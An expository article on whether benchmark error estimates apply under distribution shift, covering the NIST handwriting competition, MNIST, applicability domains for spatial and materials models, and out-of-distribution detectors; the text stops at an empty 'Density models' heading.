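# Whether benchmark error estimates apply to inputs outside the distribution they were validated on

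## What a benchmark error measures and when it carries over

A benchmark is a set of inputs with known correct answers, such as images of handwritten digits labeled with the digit each writer meant. To test a machine-learning model (a program that has learned from examples how to turn inputs into answers), an evaluator runs the model on the benchmark and calculates the share of its answers that are wrong, called the test error. Because the benchmark's correct answers are already known, the test error is mainly useful for predicting how often the model will be wrong on inputs that nobody has checked. When used this way, the test error is an error estimate, and it is difficult to know which new inputs the estimate applies to.

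### An average over a distribution

Suppose that inputs $x$ and their correct answers $y$ arrive at random, some pairs more often than others, and let the probability distribution $P$ describe how common each pair is. The error of a model $h$ under $P$ is its probability of a wrong answer:

$$R_P(h) = P(h(x) \neq y)$$

Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody has all the pairs. An evaluator can draw $m$ of them and count the mistakes:

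$$\hat R(h) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers}}{m}$$

The distribution that supplied the test inputs is the validated distribution. (Where answers can be partly right, an average loss, meaning a penalty per answer, replaces the share of wrong ones.)

Because the test inputs are drawn at random from $P$, each has probability $R_P(h)$ of being one that the model gets wrong. The expected test error is therefore $R_P(h)$, which is also the risk on the next input from $P$. This requires no assumption about the task, the inner workings of the model or the number of possible inputs. It does require new samples to come from the same distribution as the test, a condition that Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) state at the start of *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. The test sample must also have played no part in building the model. *Estimating the risk with a test sample* extends this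 condition to the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that a developer picks by trial. A developer who keeps the settings that score best on the test has partly selected for luck on those inputs.

How far can the test error stray from the true one by chance? Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit for independent draws:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat R(h) - R_P(h)| > \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2\epsilon^2 m}$$

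Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $m$ to 1,000 gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2000}$, or about 0.043. So 1,000 tests are enough to estimate the error to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many tests, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so its margins are wider than necessary when errors are rare. The usual normal approximation gives narrower margins. For an error of 1% on 10,000 test examples, *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) uses it to get a margin of 0.2 percentage points, where Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.4. The paper adds that such a margin is valid for only one use of the test set. It calculates that an error of 2% on 10,000 examples has a margin of roughly 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.5 points after 50 experiments on the same examples.

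All these margins cover only sampling error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recently tried to get evaluators of AI systems to state which quantity they are estimating. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. They treat the benchmark questions as a sample from that population, so they don't apply to questions outside it.

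### The NIST handwriting test

NIST had provided a clear case of this three decades earlier, in a 1992 competition it ran with the US Census Bureau for programs that read handwritten characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that entrants first received training characters taken from forms that 2,100 Census field workers had filled in. The test characters came later, from 500 high-school students who had completed the same kind of form as a short exercise in class.

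Many entrants had tested their programs in the standard way, on a held-out part of the training collection, and had found error rates below 1%. They did much worse on the official test, and LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many were "distressed". Only about half of the systems had digit error rates under 5%. The test digits were readable, since a person who classified the first 10,000 got only 1.57% wrong.

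Patrick Grother of NIST then measured the gap with one fixed method, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a character according to the training characters it most resembles. He divided the writers of each population into ten blocks, trained the classifier on nine blocks from one population, and tested it on held-out writers from that population and on writers from the other.

| Characters | Train on census workers, test on census workers | Train on census workers, test on students | Train on students, test on students | Train on students, test on census workers |
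|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.7% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Capitals | 14.2% | 19.4% | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Lower case | 19.6% | 23.5% | 19.2% | 25.9% |

For digits, the error estimate from census workers was too low by a factor of four when applied to students, while the estimate from students was close to the error measured on census workers (3.8% estimated, 3.5% measured). Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the students' digits include the census workers' styles and others. For letters, each group's estimate was too low for the other group, so worse handwriting among the students can't be the whole explanation. Each group wrote letters that the other group's samples had not prepared the classifier to recognize.

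One such difference was the European seven, with a bar through the stem, which was far more common among the students. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data, its digit error on the test fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. Another difference came from how the data were collected. NIST had cut the census forms into single characters with an older program that often failed on characters that touched or overlapped, so the hardest census digits may never have entered the collection. Wilkinson and colleagues allow that this could account for the whole difference between the two sets of digits. The entrants' forecasts failed either way, and the collection process should be counted as part of the distribution.

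LeCun and colleagues split the data again because they wanted to use learning methods whose theory assumes that training and test data share a distribution, and NIST's split violated that assumption. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits each, and filled up both sets to 60,000 with census workers' digits. The result, MNIST ("modified NIST"), was a standard machine learning benchmark for decades. They used only 10,000 of the test digits themselves, and their LeNet 5 network misread 0.9% of these.

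That figure is a fair estimate of the error on more digits from the same mixture. Yadav and Bottou checked this on the 50,000 missing test digits, which they reconstructed. A network similar to LeNet 5 misclassified 0.82% of the familiar 10,000 test digits and 1.08% of the 50,000, a small gap compared with the jump from 1.7% to 6.8%. But the mixture is artificial. Of the 10,000 test digits, 5,001 come from students and 4,999 from 48 census workers, whose clean digits contribute little to the total error. If they contributed none, an overall error of 0.9% would mean about 1.8% on the students' digits. MNIST gives no estimate of the error for a bank whose customers write like neither group.

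### Four ways in which inputs can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the validated distribution and the distribution $Q$ of inputs the model receives in use. Different shifts make an error estimate unreliable in different ways.

In the mildest kind of shift, every type of input that occurs in use also appeared in the test, but in different proportions. This happens, for example, when a system that reads handwriting is used in a country where crossed sevens are more common. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of demographic groups that are a minority in the training data but a majority among the people the model is used on. The evaluator has at least some evidence about every type of input, and could reweight the average error to match the new proportions if the error for each type is known.

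Reweighting doesn't help with inputs from regions that the test never sampled. In another case from Yu and colleagues, an object-recognition model may be tested only on photographs and then used on paintings. The correct label for a painted dog is still "dog", but none of the test inputs directly show whether the model will produce it.

Correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. A vertical stroke with a long upstroke at its top is a 1 in many Europeans' handwriting and a 7 in many Americans'. A model that reads it as a 7 is right for one group and wrong for the other. Any check that uses only the inputs will miss this change because the inputs are identical.

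Finally, the new inputs may belong to classes that the benchmark did not include. The NIST collection contains letters as well as digits, and *EMNIST* (2017) turned them into a benchmark in the style of MNIST. A digit classifier given a handwritten "g" can only output one of ten digits, so its error on letters is 100%, however low its error on digits.

Real shifts combine these. The students' digits certainly brought a new mix, and quite possibly shapes that no census worker had produced.

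### How far the error can move

There is a general limit on the damage, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let $W$ be the set of all pairs of input and correct answer on which the model is wrong. The error under the validated distribution is then $P(W)$, the probability of landing in $W$, and the error in use is $Q(W)$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any set whatever:

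$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Since $W$ is one of the sets $A$, the disagreement about $W$ cannot be larger than the maximum:

$$|R_P(h) - R_Q(h)| \le TV(P,Q)$$

A digit reader might be tested on inputs that come 90% from census workers and 10% from students, then used where the proportions are 60% and 40%. If each group writes as before, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 0.3, so the error can change by at most 30 percentage points. Grother's error rates for training on census workers are 1.7% on census workers and 6.8% on students. At those rates, the error would rise from 2.2% to 3.7%. The bound is correct but much larger than this rise, because it also has to cover a model that fails on everything students write and on nothing else, which most models don't do.

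The bound is uninformative when the two distributions don't overlap. If every pair met in use had probability zero under $P$, the distance is 1, and the inequality only limits the change in error to 100 percentage points. This happens when a digit reader is shown letters, and its error does rise to 100%. It also happens with digits from a scanner that leaves a faint speck in the corner of every image, if no earlier image had a speck. None of the new images could have appeared under $P$, so the distance is again 1, but a sensible model would probably read them about as well as before.

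Total variation counts only exact matches, not resemblance. Yet people rely on resemblance when they expect a model to cope with the speck, and Yu and colleagues note that no model could generalise to inputs that bear no resemblance to what it learned from. Applying an error estimate beyond exact overlap requires an argument about which inputs are alike, and in what respect.

### The argument from resemblance

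A hypothetical benchmark with 1,000 tests illustrates that argument. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it answers. Distances between representations show which inputs the model treats as similar. The test inputs fall into four clusters, which are groups of inputs whose representations lie close together, with sparser regions around them.

| Cluster | Tests | Errors | Error rate |
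|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| B | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| C | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| D | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% |

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error under the validated distribution lies between 1.4% and 10.0%, with 95% confidence. This interval applies to the whole mixture of four clusters. None of the clusters has the measured overall error rate of 5.7%, and cluster D accounts for a twentieth of the tests but more than a third of the errors.

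A new input may come from a source that differs from the validated distribution. The usual argument for applying the benchmark to it is roughly that the input resembles ones we tested and belongs to cluster A, and the model got 2% of A wrong, so the chance of an error here is about 2%. This inference rests on five premises.

1. A novelty score, a number for how unlike the known inputs a new one is, shows whether the input lies where tests were made. Without this premise the argument can't start. Every input has some nearest cluster, however far away, and a painting or a handwritten letter would simply inherit that cluster's error rate.

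2. Inputs in the same cluster have the same correct answer. This is the cluster assumption. The evaluator knows the right answers for the tested inputs only, and the assumption extends them to the new one. It is needed because the novelty score looks at the input alone: an input can sit in the middle of A and still call for a different answer from its neighbours.

3. The clusters stay the same. The figure of 2% belongs to a group of inputs that the evaluator found in one sample, with one representation, at one date. Whoever uses the figure later has to be able to find that group again, and this matters in practice because test material itself drifts, as Thomas and colleagues show for text from different years.

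4. The evaluator sampled each cluster densely enough. This premise turns a count of errors into a rate that one can trust. Hoeffding's inequality applies inside a cluster just as it does to the whole benchmark, but with the cluster's own number of tests as $m$, so the 50 tests in D have to support the figure for D by themselves.

5. The model's error is even inside a cluster. The second premise concerns the correct answers, whereas this one concerns the model's mistakes, and it is needed for the last step, from the cluster to the single input. The 2% for A is itself an average. If the ten errors in A all came from one small corner, an input in that corner would run a much higher risk than 2%, and an input elsewhere in A a lower one.

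## Using novelty detection to mark where the error applies

The argument from resemblance starts with a novelty score, and Christopher Bishop proposed a way to calculate one in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industry's adoption of neural networks was being limited by the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as one likely source of errors, and studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the output.

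### Why density matters

A network learns by reducing its average loss over the training inputs. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss to expect on input $x$, for instance the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer, and let $p(x)$ be the density of training inputs around $x$. The average is then

$$E = \int \ell(x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

Errors count toward the average in proportion to how often inputs occur nearby. Suppose one training input in 10,000 comes from a particular region. Being wrong by 10 units throughout that region adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the average squared error, the same as being wrong by 0.1 units everywhere. Training therefore does little to correct mistakes where inputs are sparse, and the test error does little to reveal them, because test inputs from the same distribution are just as sparse there.

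An estimate of the input density $p(x)$ is a natural novelty score, with lower density meaning higher novelty. In *Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) writes that the reliability of a prediction depends on the input distribution, as well as on uncertainty in the network's parameters and random noise in the correct answers.

Bishop demonstrated his 1994 procedure on oil pipeline monitoring. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes the task of monitoring a mixture of oil, water and gas as it flows through a pipe, without intruding on the pipe. The chapter recommends learning from labelled examples for problems like this because a model based on physical principles is often difficult or impossible to build. Without such a model, an engineer can't easily check a surprising output against theory, which makes a warning about unfamiliar inputs more useful.

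One might hope that the network's own confidence would give the same warning. Bishop does recommend that a classifier refuse to decide when its highest class probability is too low, for example by passing a doubtful medical image to a human expert. But this catches inputs that lie where two classes overlap, which is a different problem from novelty. For two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width $\sigma$, with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, he derives the probability of the first class as

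$$P(C_1|x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+w_0)}}, \qquad w = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the centres are 1 and −1, the width is 1 and the classes are equally common, then $w = 2$ and $w_0 = 0$. At $x = 10$ the formula gives the second class a probability of about two in a billion, but inputs are more than $10^{17}$ times rarer at 10 than at 1. Such near-certainty about the class is justified only if both classes keep their bell shape that far out, and no realistic training set could show whether they do.

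### The area of applicability

A novelty score used with an error estimate needs a cutoff that is connected to the estimate. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, devised one for environmental maps. To make such a map, a mapmaker might sample soil at some places, train a model to predict soil properties from variables that are available everywhere, such as temperature and rainfall, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. Meyer and Pebesma give the example of a global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms) that covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although it has no training data from either. Mapmakers often leave out Antarctica because it is plainly unlike the sampled places. Other places can also be far from the training data because they combine ordinary temperatures and ordinary rainfall in an unusual way, which is much harder for an expert to notice.

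The error estimate for such a map usually comes from cross-validation. The modeller divides the samples into groups called folds, trains the model on all but one, measures the error on the remaining fold, and repeats this for every fold. Because the predictions are numbers, the error is usually a root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true values. *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020 preprint) defines the area of applicability as the area where the cross-validation error applies on average.

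Their novelty score is a dissimilarity index. They first put the variables on a common scale, by subtracting each variable's mean over the training samples and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Otherwise rainfall in millimetres would swamp temperature in degrees. They then multiply each variable by its importance $w_j$ to the model:

$$x'_j = w_j\,\frac{x_j - \bar x_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Their model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A variable's importance is the increase in the forest's squared error when that variable's values are shuffled among the samples. Two places that differ only in a variable the forest hardly uses therefore count as close together.

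For each new place $k$, they find the distance $d_k$ to the nearest training sample in these rescaled variables, and divide it by $\bar d$, the average distance between all pairs of training samples:

$$DI_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar d}, \qquad d_k = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j (x'_{kj} - x'_{ij})^2}$$

In the preprint's example, a new place is 2.46 away from its nearest training sample and the training samples are 2.29 apart on average, so the index is 2.46/2.29 = 1.07. An index of 0 would mean that a training sample had exactly the same values as the new place. An index above 1 is high because the new place is then further from its nearest training sample than training samples are from each other on average.

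The cutoff comes from the cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the same index for every training sample, but measure the distance to the nearest sample in a different fold. The model had learned from those other folds when it predicted this sample, so the resulting values show how novel the inputs were during validation. A new place that is more novel than those inputs lies outside the area.

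The two versions of the paper differ on what counts as more novel. The preprint sets the threshold at the 0.95 quantile, the value that 95% of the training samples fall below. The published article uses the largest value left after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) above the 75th percentile. In its worked example, the average distance between training samples is 124.1. One training sample is 90.28 from its nearest neighbour in another fold, so its index is 90.28/124.1, or 0.73. A new input at a distance of 114.05 has an index of 0.92, which is above the threshold.

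### Tests on simulated maps

The true values between samples on a real map are unknown, so Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated data. They created 81 artificial variables across Europe from real climate data and sampled each at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random locations, with three repetitions per sample size, for a total of 972 simulations. They trained a random forest on each sample and compared its predictions with the true values at all 81,796 points on the map. The actual error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability and was considerably higher outside it.

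They describe one of these simulations in more detail, with 50 samples and true values between 0 and 1.

| | Rule in the 2020 preprint | Rule in the 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the index | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Cross-validation error | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Actual error inside the area | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Actual error outside the area | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The places with high index values included the Alps and the west coast of Norway, whose climates the samples had missed. The error over the whole map was 0.10. Combined with the article's errors of 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it, this implies that about 3% of the map was outside the area but produced roughly half of the total squared error.

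A common alternative measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of the forest's trees differ. In the same simulation, these differences had a quite different pattern from the actual errors. Trees trained on the same samples can easily give similar predictions for a place unlike any of those samples. The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual errors, or 0.62 without the weighting by importance.

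The simulations are still a favourable setting. For the preprint, Meyer and Pebesma tried six quantiles and chose 0.95 because it reduced the average difference between the two errors to 0.002, so the close match under that rule partly results from that choice. The later rule uses a standard definition of outliers and also did well, but it was tested on simulations of the same design. The artificial variables are also clear functions of the climate, so most of the error comes from gaps in the samples. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error in harder prediction tasks, where much of the error has other causes.

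They also point out that the boundary can change when a modeller transforms a variable. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm doesn't affect a random forest's predictions, because its trees only split on whether a value is above or below a cutoff, but it does change how far apart places are in rainfall. Two mapmakers could therefore publish identical predictions and cross-validation errors but different areas of applicability.

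### Why the boundary depends on the folds

Field samples often come in tight groups, because taking ten samples at one site is cheaper than visiting ten sites. If the modeller assigns such samples to folds at random, almost every sample has a near-duplicate in another fold. This makes the test easy, so the cross-validation error is low. The distances between folds are also tiny, so the novelty threshold is low and most of the map falls outside the area where the error applies.

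If each group of samples stays in one fold, the model has to predict places less like its training data, so the cross-validation error rises and the area of applicability grows. Meyer and Pebesma compared results with and without this grouping on 500 samples around 50 places. A tutorial for CAST, the software package in which they published the method, repeats the comparison with about 75 samples around 15 places.

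| Samples | Folds | Cross-validation error | Actual error inside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 around 50 places | Random | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| 500 around 50 places | Groups kept together | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| About 75 around 15 places | Random | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| About 75 around 15 places | Groups kept together | 0.087 | 0.121 |

For each set of samples, both cross-validation errors are legitimate estimates, but the lower one, from random folds, applies only to a small area, while the other applies to a larger one. The training data alone can't determine the area, since they are the same in both rows.

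The agreement across the 972 simulations is an average, and the estimate for a single map can be far too high or too low. In the table's smaller example, the actual error was 39% higher than the estimate when groups were kept together, and less than half the estimate when folds were random. The CAST tutorial counts this as high agreement, which seems generous.

Grother's handwriting experiment involved the same trade-off. His 1.7% error was a reasonable forecast for other census workers. He measured the 6.8% error on students, whose handwriting was further from the training data, so it is more relevant to a bank whose customers are also not represented in that data.

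A modeller can therefore extend the boundary by validating across larger gaps. Meyer and Pebesma do this by forming folds from clusters of similar samples and making the clusters fewer and larger. In the example with 500 samples, this raised the highest usable index from 0.50 to 0.79, with higher errors toward the upper end. The method is limited by how different the training samples are from each other, so lowland samples can't provide an error estimate for high mountains, however they are grouped.

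### From distance to density

Chemists had worked on the same problem earlier. Their quantitative structure-activity relationship models use features of a molecule's structure to predict what it will do, such as how strongly it affects a biological target. Meyer and Pebesma note that chemists use the term "domain of applicability" for the set of molecules for which such a model is suitable.

A simple way to define a domain is to take the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training input. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the training inputs lie on a circle, the convex hull is the whole disc, so an input at the centre counts as inside the domain even though there are no training data near it. Checking that each variable is within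 its observed range has the same problem.

Distance to the nearest training input works for the circle, because the centre is far from every point on it. But it doesn't distinguish an input near one isolated training example from an input near many. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge this, and *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance.

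Schultz and colleagues use kernel density estimation instead. They place a small bump, called a kernel, on each training input and add the bumps together to estimate the density at any point. Their dissimilarity $d$ compares the density at the new input with the highest density at any training input $a$:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{KDE(x)}{\max_a KDE(a)}$$

For example, suppose the training inputs are at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. Each kernel has height $1-u^2$, where $u$ is the distance from its centre divided by 2, and is zero beyond a distance of 2. New inputs at 0.5 and 10.5 are equally far from their nearest training input, but three kernels overlap at 0.5 and only one covers 10.5, so $d$ is 0.075 for the first and 0.625 for the second. Inputs at 6 and 1,000 both have $d = 1$, because $d$ is the same for all inputs more than 2 away from every training input.

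### Four definitions of a domain

There is no agreed standard for deciding which inputs belong to a model's domain, so Schultz and colleagues tested their score against four definitions. They used data on the strength of steels, the embrittlement of irradiated steels, the diffusion of impurities in metals, and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, plus one synthetic data set. For the three definitions based on errors, they combined the five data sets with four types of model, giving 20 cases per definition. They held out both random folds and whole clusters so that the test inputs would vary in how much they differed from the training data.

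The last column of the table uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in the domain, and recall is the share of inputs in the domain that the method accepts. F1 reaches 1 when both are perfect.

| Basis | What counts as in the domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Materials that experts consider similar to the training data | F1 from 0.71 to 1.00 in 6 cases |
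| Single errors | A prediction with a smaller error than one would typically get by always guessing the average | F1 of at least 0.7 in 18 of 20 cases |
| Grouped errors | A group of predictions with similar $d$ whose RMSE is lower than that of guessing the average | F1 of 1.00 in 16 of 20 cases |
| Uncertainty | A group whose stated uncertainties match its errors better than those of a naive model | F1 of 1.00 in 9 of 20 cases |

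The grouped results show most clearly that errors grow with dissimilarity. For steel strength, a random forest did worse than guessing the average on every group with $d$ above 0.85 and better on every group below. Schultz and colleagues caution that perfect F1 scores like this one are partly due to how they formed the groups and to choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same data.

The results for single errors are weaker than they look. With a random forest on the superconductor data, 62% of the predictions were in the domain. The threshold with the highest F1 (0.77) had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1.00, the same as accepting every input. The same is true of seven of the 20 cases. In those cases, inputs with lower $d$ were still more often in the domain, but choosing the threshold with the highest F1 discarded that information.

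A user can choose a stricter threshold, but it can reject more suitable inputs. In the chemical test on the diffusion data, 95% of the materials with $d$ below 0.45 were chemically suitable, but accepting only those materials rejected 80% of the suitable ones.

The fourth definition concerns miscalibration. The models give each prediction an uncertainty $\sigma$, and if these uncertainties are right, the errors divided by their $\sigma$ should follow a standard normal distribution. Miscalibration is the area between the cumulative curves of the actual values and the normal distribution. With random forests it generally increased with $d$, so at high dissimilarity the predictions were worse and their uncertainties were less reliable. The relationship was less consistent for other models. In two of the 20 cases the score did worse than the baseline of accepting everything, and in one no group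 met the standard.

Schultz and colleagues also found that the method fails if the model hasn't learned anything, if the uncertainties are badly calibrated to begin with, or if the data can't be divided into distinct clusters, which leaves no clearly dissimilar inputs to test on. They expected it to have trouble with large numbers of variables too, since densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions. On the diffusion data, F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 variables than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

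The score is much better at identifying very poor predictions than very accurate ones. With a random forest on the synthetic data, precision was 0.93 when a prediction only had to beat guessing the average. When Schultz and colleagues required an error one hundredth as large, precision dropped to 0.19.

The evidence so far comes from tabular data with well-chosen variables. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) added density-based domains to random forests for 33 properties of materials. The study left out models that work from the full arrangement of atoms, partly because nobody had validated the domain method for such models. Schultz and colleagues suggest one could estimate density in a neural network's representation of images or text, but they did not try it.

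### An average inside the boundary

A prediction can fall inside the boundary and still be poor. The CAST tutorial includes a model of soil moisture trained on measurements from 42 sites, and the squared correlation between its cross-validated predictions and the measurements was about 0.005. The tutorial still draws an area of applicability for this nearly useless model. That is consistent with the definition, since the model should perform about as badly inside the area as it did in validation. Schultz and colleagues would classify such a model differently. When they shuffled the correct answers so that there was nothing to learn, every group of predictions ended up outside the domain. Their error-based definitions are useful for deciding whether to rely on a prediction, while the area of applicability is closer to what one needs for deciding whether an error estimate carries over.

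Even then, the estimate carries over only as an average, and only under a condition on the new inputs. Let $A$ be the region inside the boundary, and let $q(x|A)$ be the density of the new inputs that fall in it. If the correct answers are the same as before, the error on those inputs is

$$\int_A \ell(x)\, q(x|A)\, dx$$

The error measured in validation is the same integral with the density of the validation inputs in place of $q$. The two errors are equal if the new inputs have the same distribution over $A$ as the validation inputs, or if the expected loss is the same throughout $A$. A boundary guarantees neither condition, because it only separates inputs that have a close enough match from inputs that don't.

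In the hypothetical benchmark with four clusters, the evaluator tested 50 inputs from cluster D, and the model was wrong on 40% of them. A new input from D has close matches among those 50, so it would normally fall inside the boundary. A user whose inputs all came from D should therefore expect an error of about 40%, not the 5.7% that supposedly applies inside the boundary.

Meyer and Pebesma try to estimate the error separately for each level of dissimilarity, rather than as a single average. This worked well in their example with 500 samples, where they averaged errors over small groups of predictions with similar index values. A smooth curve relating the index to the error explained 82% of the variation between these groups. Across the 972 simulations, however, the local estimates explained only 21% of the variation in the actual errors inside the area, so most of that variation came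 from something other than distance from the training data.

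## Why novelty and error can come apart

A novelty score doesn't measure whether the model's answer is correct, so a model can be right about a novel input and wrong about a familiar one. For example, each combination of novelty and error can occur in a model that reads digits.

| Input | Answer | Example | Effect of a good novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | A clear 3 in a common style | Accepts a correct answer |
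| Familiar | Wrong | A 4 with a closed top, common in the test set, that the model reads as a 9 | Accepts an error |
| Novel | Right | A clear 3 from a scanner that leaves a speck in the corner | Flags a correct answer |
| Novel | Wrong | A handwritten "g" that the model reads as a 9 | Flags an error |

Suppose a model gets 45 of 900 familiar inputs wrong (5%) and 30 of 100 novel inputs wrong. A perfect novelty detector flags all 100 novel inputs. This removes only 30 of the 75 errors and discards 70 correct answers, so it is a poor error detector. But the error rate on the accepted inputs is 5%, which matches the benchmark estimate because that estimate already includes errors on familiar inputs. This holds as long as the familiar inputs arrive in the same proportions as in the test.

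A model with a good overall score can still make serious errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. A developer who tunes a model for the best overall score may end up with one that never learned the sign.

The error estimate fails when a detector misclassifies novel inputs as familiar, because errors on those inputs were never counted. Detectors for neural networks often make this mistake.

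### Two families of detectors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) examines two common families of detectors, both of which use a classifier trained only on in-distribution inputs.

One family measures distance in the network's representation $e(x)$, usually taken just before the final layer. The Mahalanobis detector calculates the centre $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely the representations spread in each direction. Its score is

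$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top$$

A low score means the input is far from every class centre. Dividing by the spread makes a step count for more in a direction where familiar inputs hardly vary. If two uncorrelated directions have variances of 1 and 100, moving 5 units from a centre along the first adds 25 to the squared distance, while the same move along the second adds only 0.25.

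The other family relies on the network's confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score $z_c$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(c|x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad s_{MSP}(x) = \max_c p(c|x)$$

The maximum softmax probability, $s_{MSP}$, is the probability the network assigns to the class it chooses. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a maximum of about 0.98, so a detector would normally accept that input. Other methods in this family use the largest logit or the entropy of the probabilities, but Li and colleagues note that $s_{MSP}$ is still competitive.

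### What the representation leaves out

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then tested it on dogs, its representations of them almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it had a 53.7% chance of scoring a random dog image as more novel than a random familiar one, barely better than guessing. The network did not need to distinguish cats from dogs for its task, since any feature that separates cats from airplanes and trucks is enough.

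A detector that works only from a network's representation can't recover differences that the network has discarded. Meyer and Pebesma's weighting of variables by importance has a milder version of this problem, because a mapmaker can still look at the original variables.

To find out how much information remains, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on representations of both familiar and novel images. Ordinary detectors are not trained on the novel ones. The familiar images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the novel ones from three other collections. Even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the harder novel images from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues treat its error (1 minus its AUROC) as irreducible for any detector that uses the same representation. This is a reasonable approximation but not a strict bound, because a nonlinear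 classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. With the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the error on the hardest collection was still over 5%.

Actual detectors did considerably worse than the oracle. One reason is that a distance adds up all the directions in the representation, including many that don't help separate familiar from novel images. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to familiar and novel images together. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and with the best of these settings, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

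Choosing which directions to keep required the novel images, and the choice didn't carry over to other kinds of novel images. For one network, 32 directions chosen using the hardest collection improved detection of the images in that collection but worsened detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals. An evaluator who doesn't know what novel inputs to expect can't know which directions to keep.

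### Confidence answers a different question

A low maximum probability means that the network has spread its probability across several classes, which can happen with a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and networks tend to give them lower maximum probabilities. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based detectors to distinguish these photographs from novel ones, the detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

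A novel input can also produce high confidence. With Bishop's formula for two bell-shaped classes, this can happen for inputs far from both. Li and colleagues measured how often it happens in 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images, and the confidence-based detectors accepted over 60% of the novel images on average.

In the earlier example with 900 familiar and 100 novel inputs, such a detector would accept 855 familiar inputs and at least 60 novel ones. If the novel inputs belong to classes that the model doesn't know, all 60 answers are wrong. Together with 5% of the 855, that makes about 103 errors among 915 accepted inputs, or 11%, more than double the benchmark's estimate. (This assumes that the rejected familiar inputs have the usual error rate. If the detector mostly rejects inputs that the model gets wrong, the increase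 is smaller.)

A novel input that a detector misses doesn't always cause an error. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96%. Confidence-based detectors accepted over 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI, which counts as a detection failure. But the task and the three possible answers are the same in SNLI, so many of the model's answers may well have been right.

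One can train a network to be unsure about novel inputs by showing it unrelated images and penalising confident answers to them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this "outlier exposure" improved detection for most collections of new classes, which the network was bound to get wrong. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of classes the network knew. These images were novel too, but the network could have classified them correctly.

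### Density models

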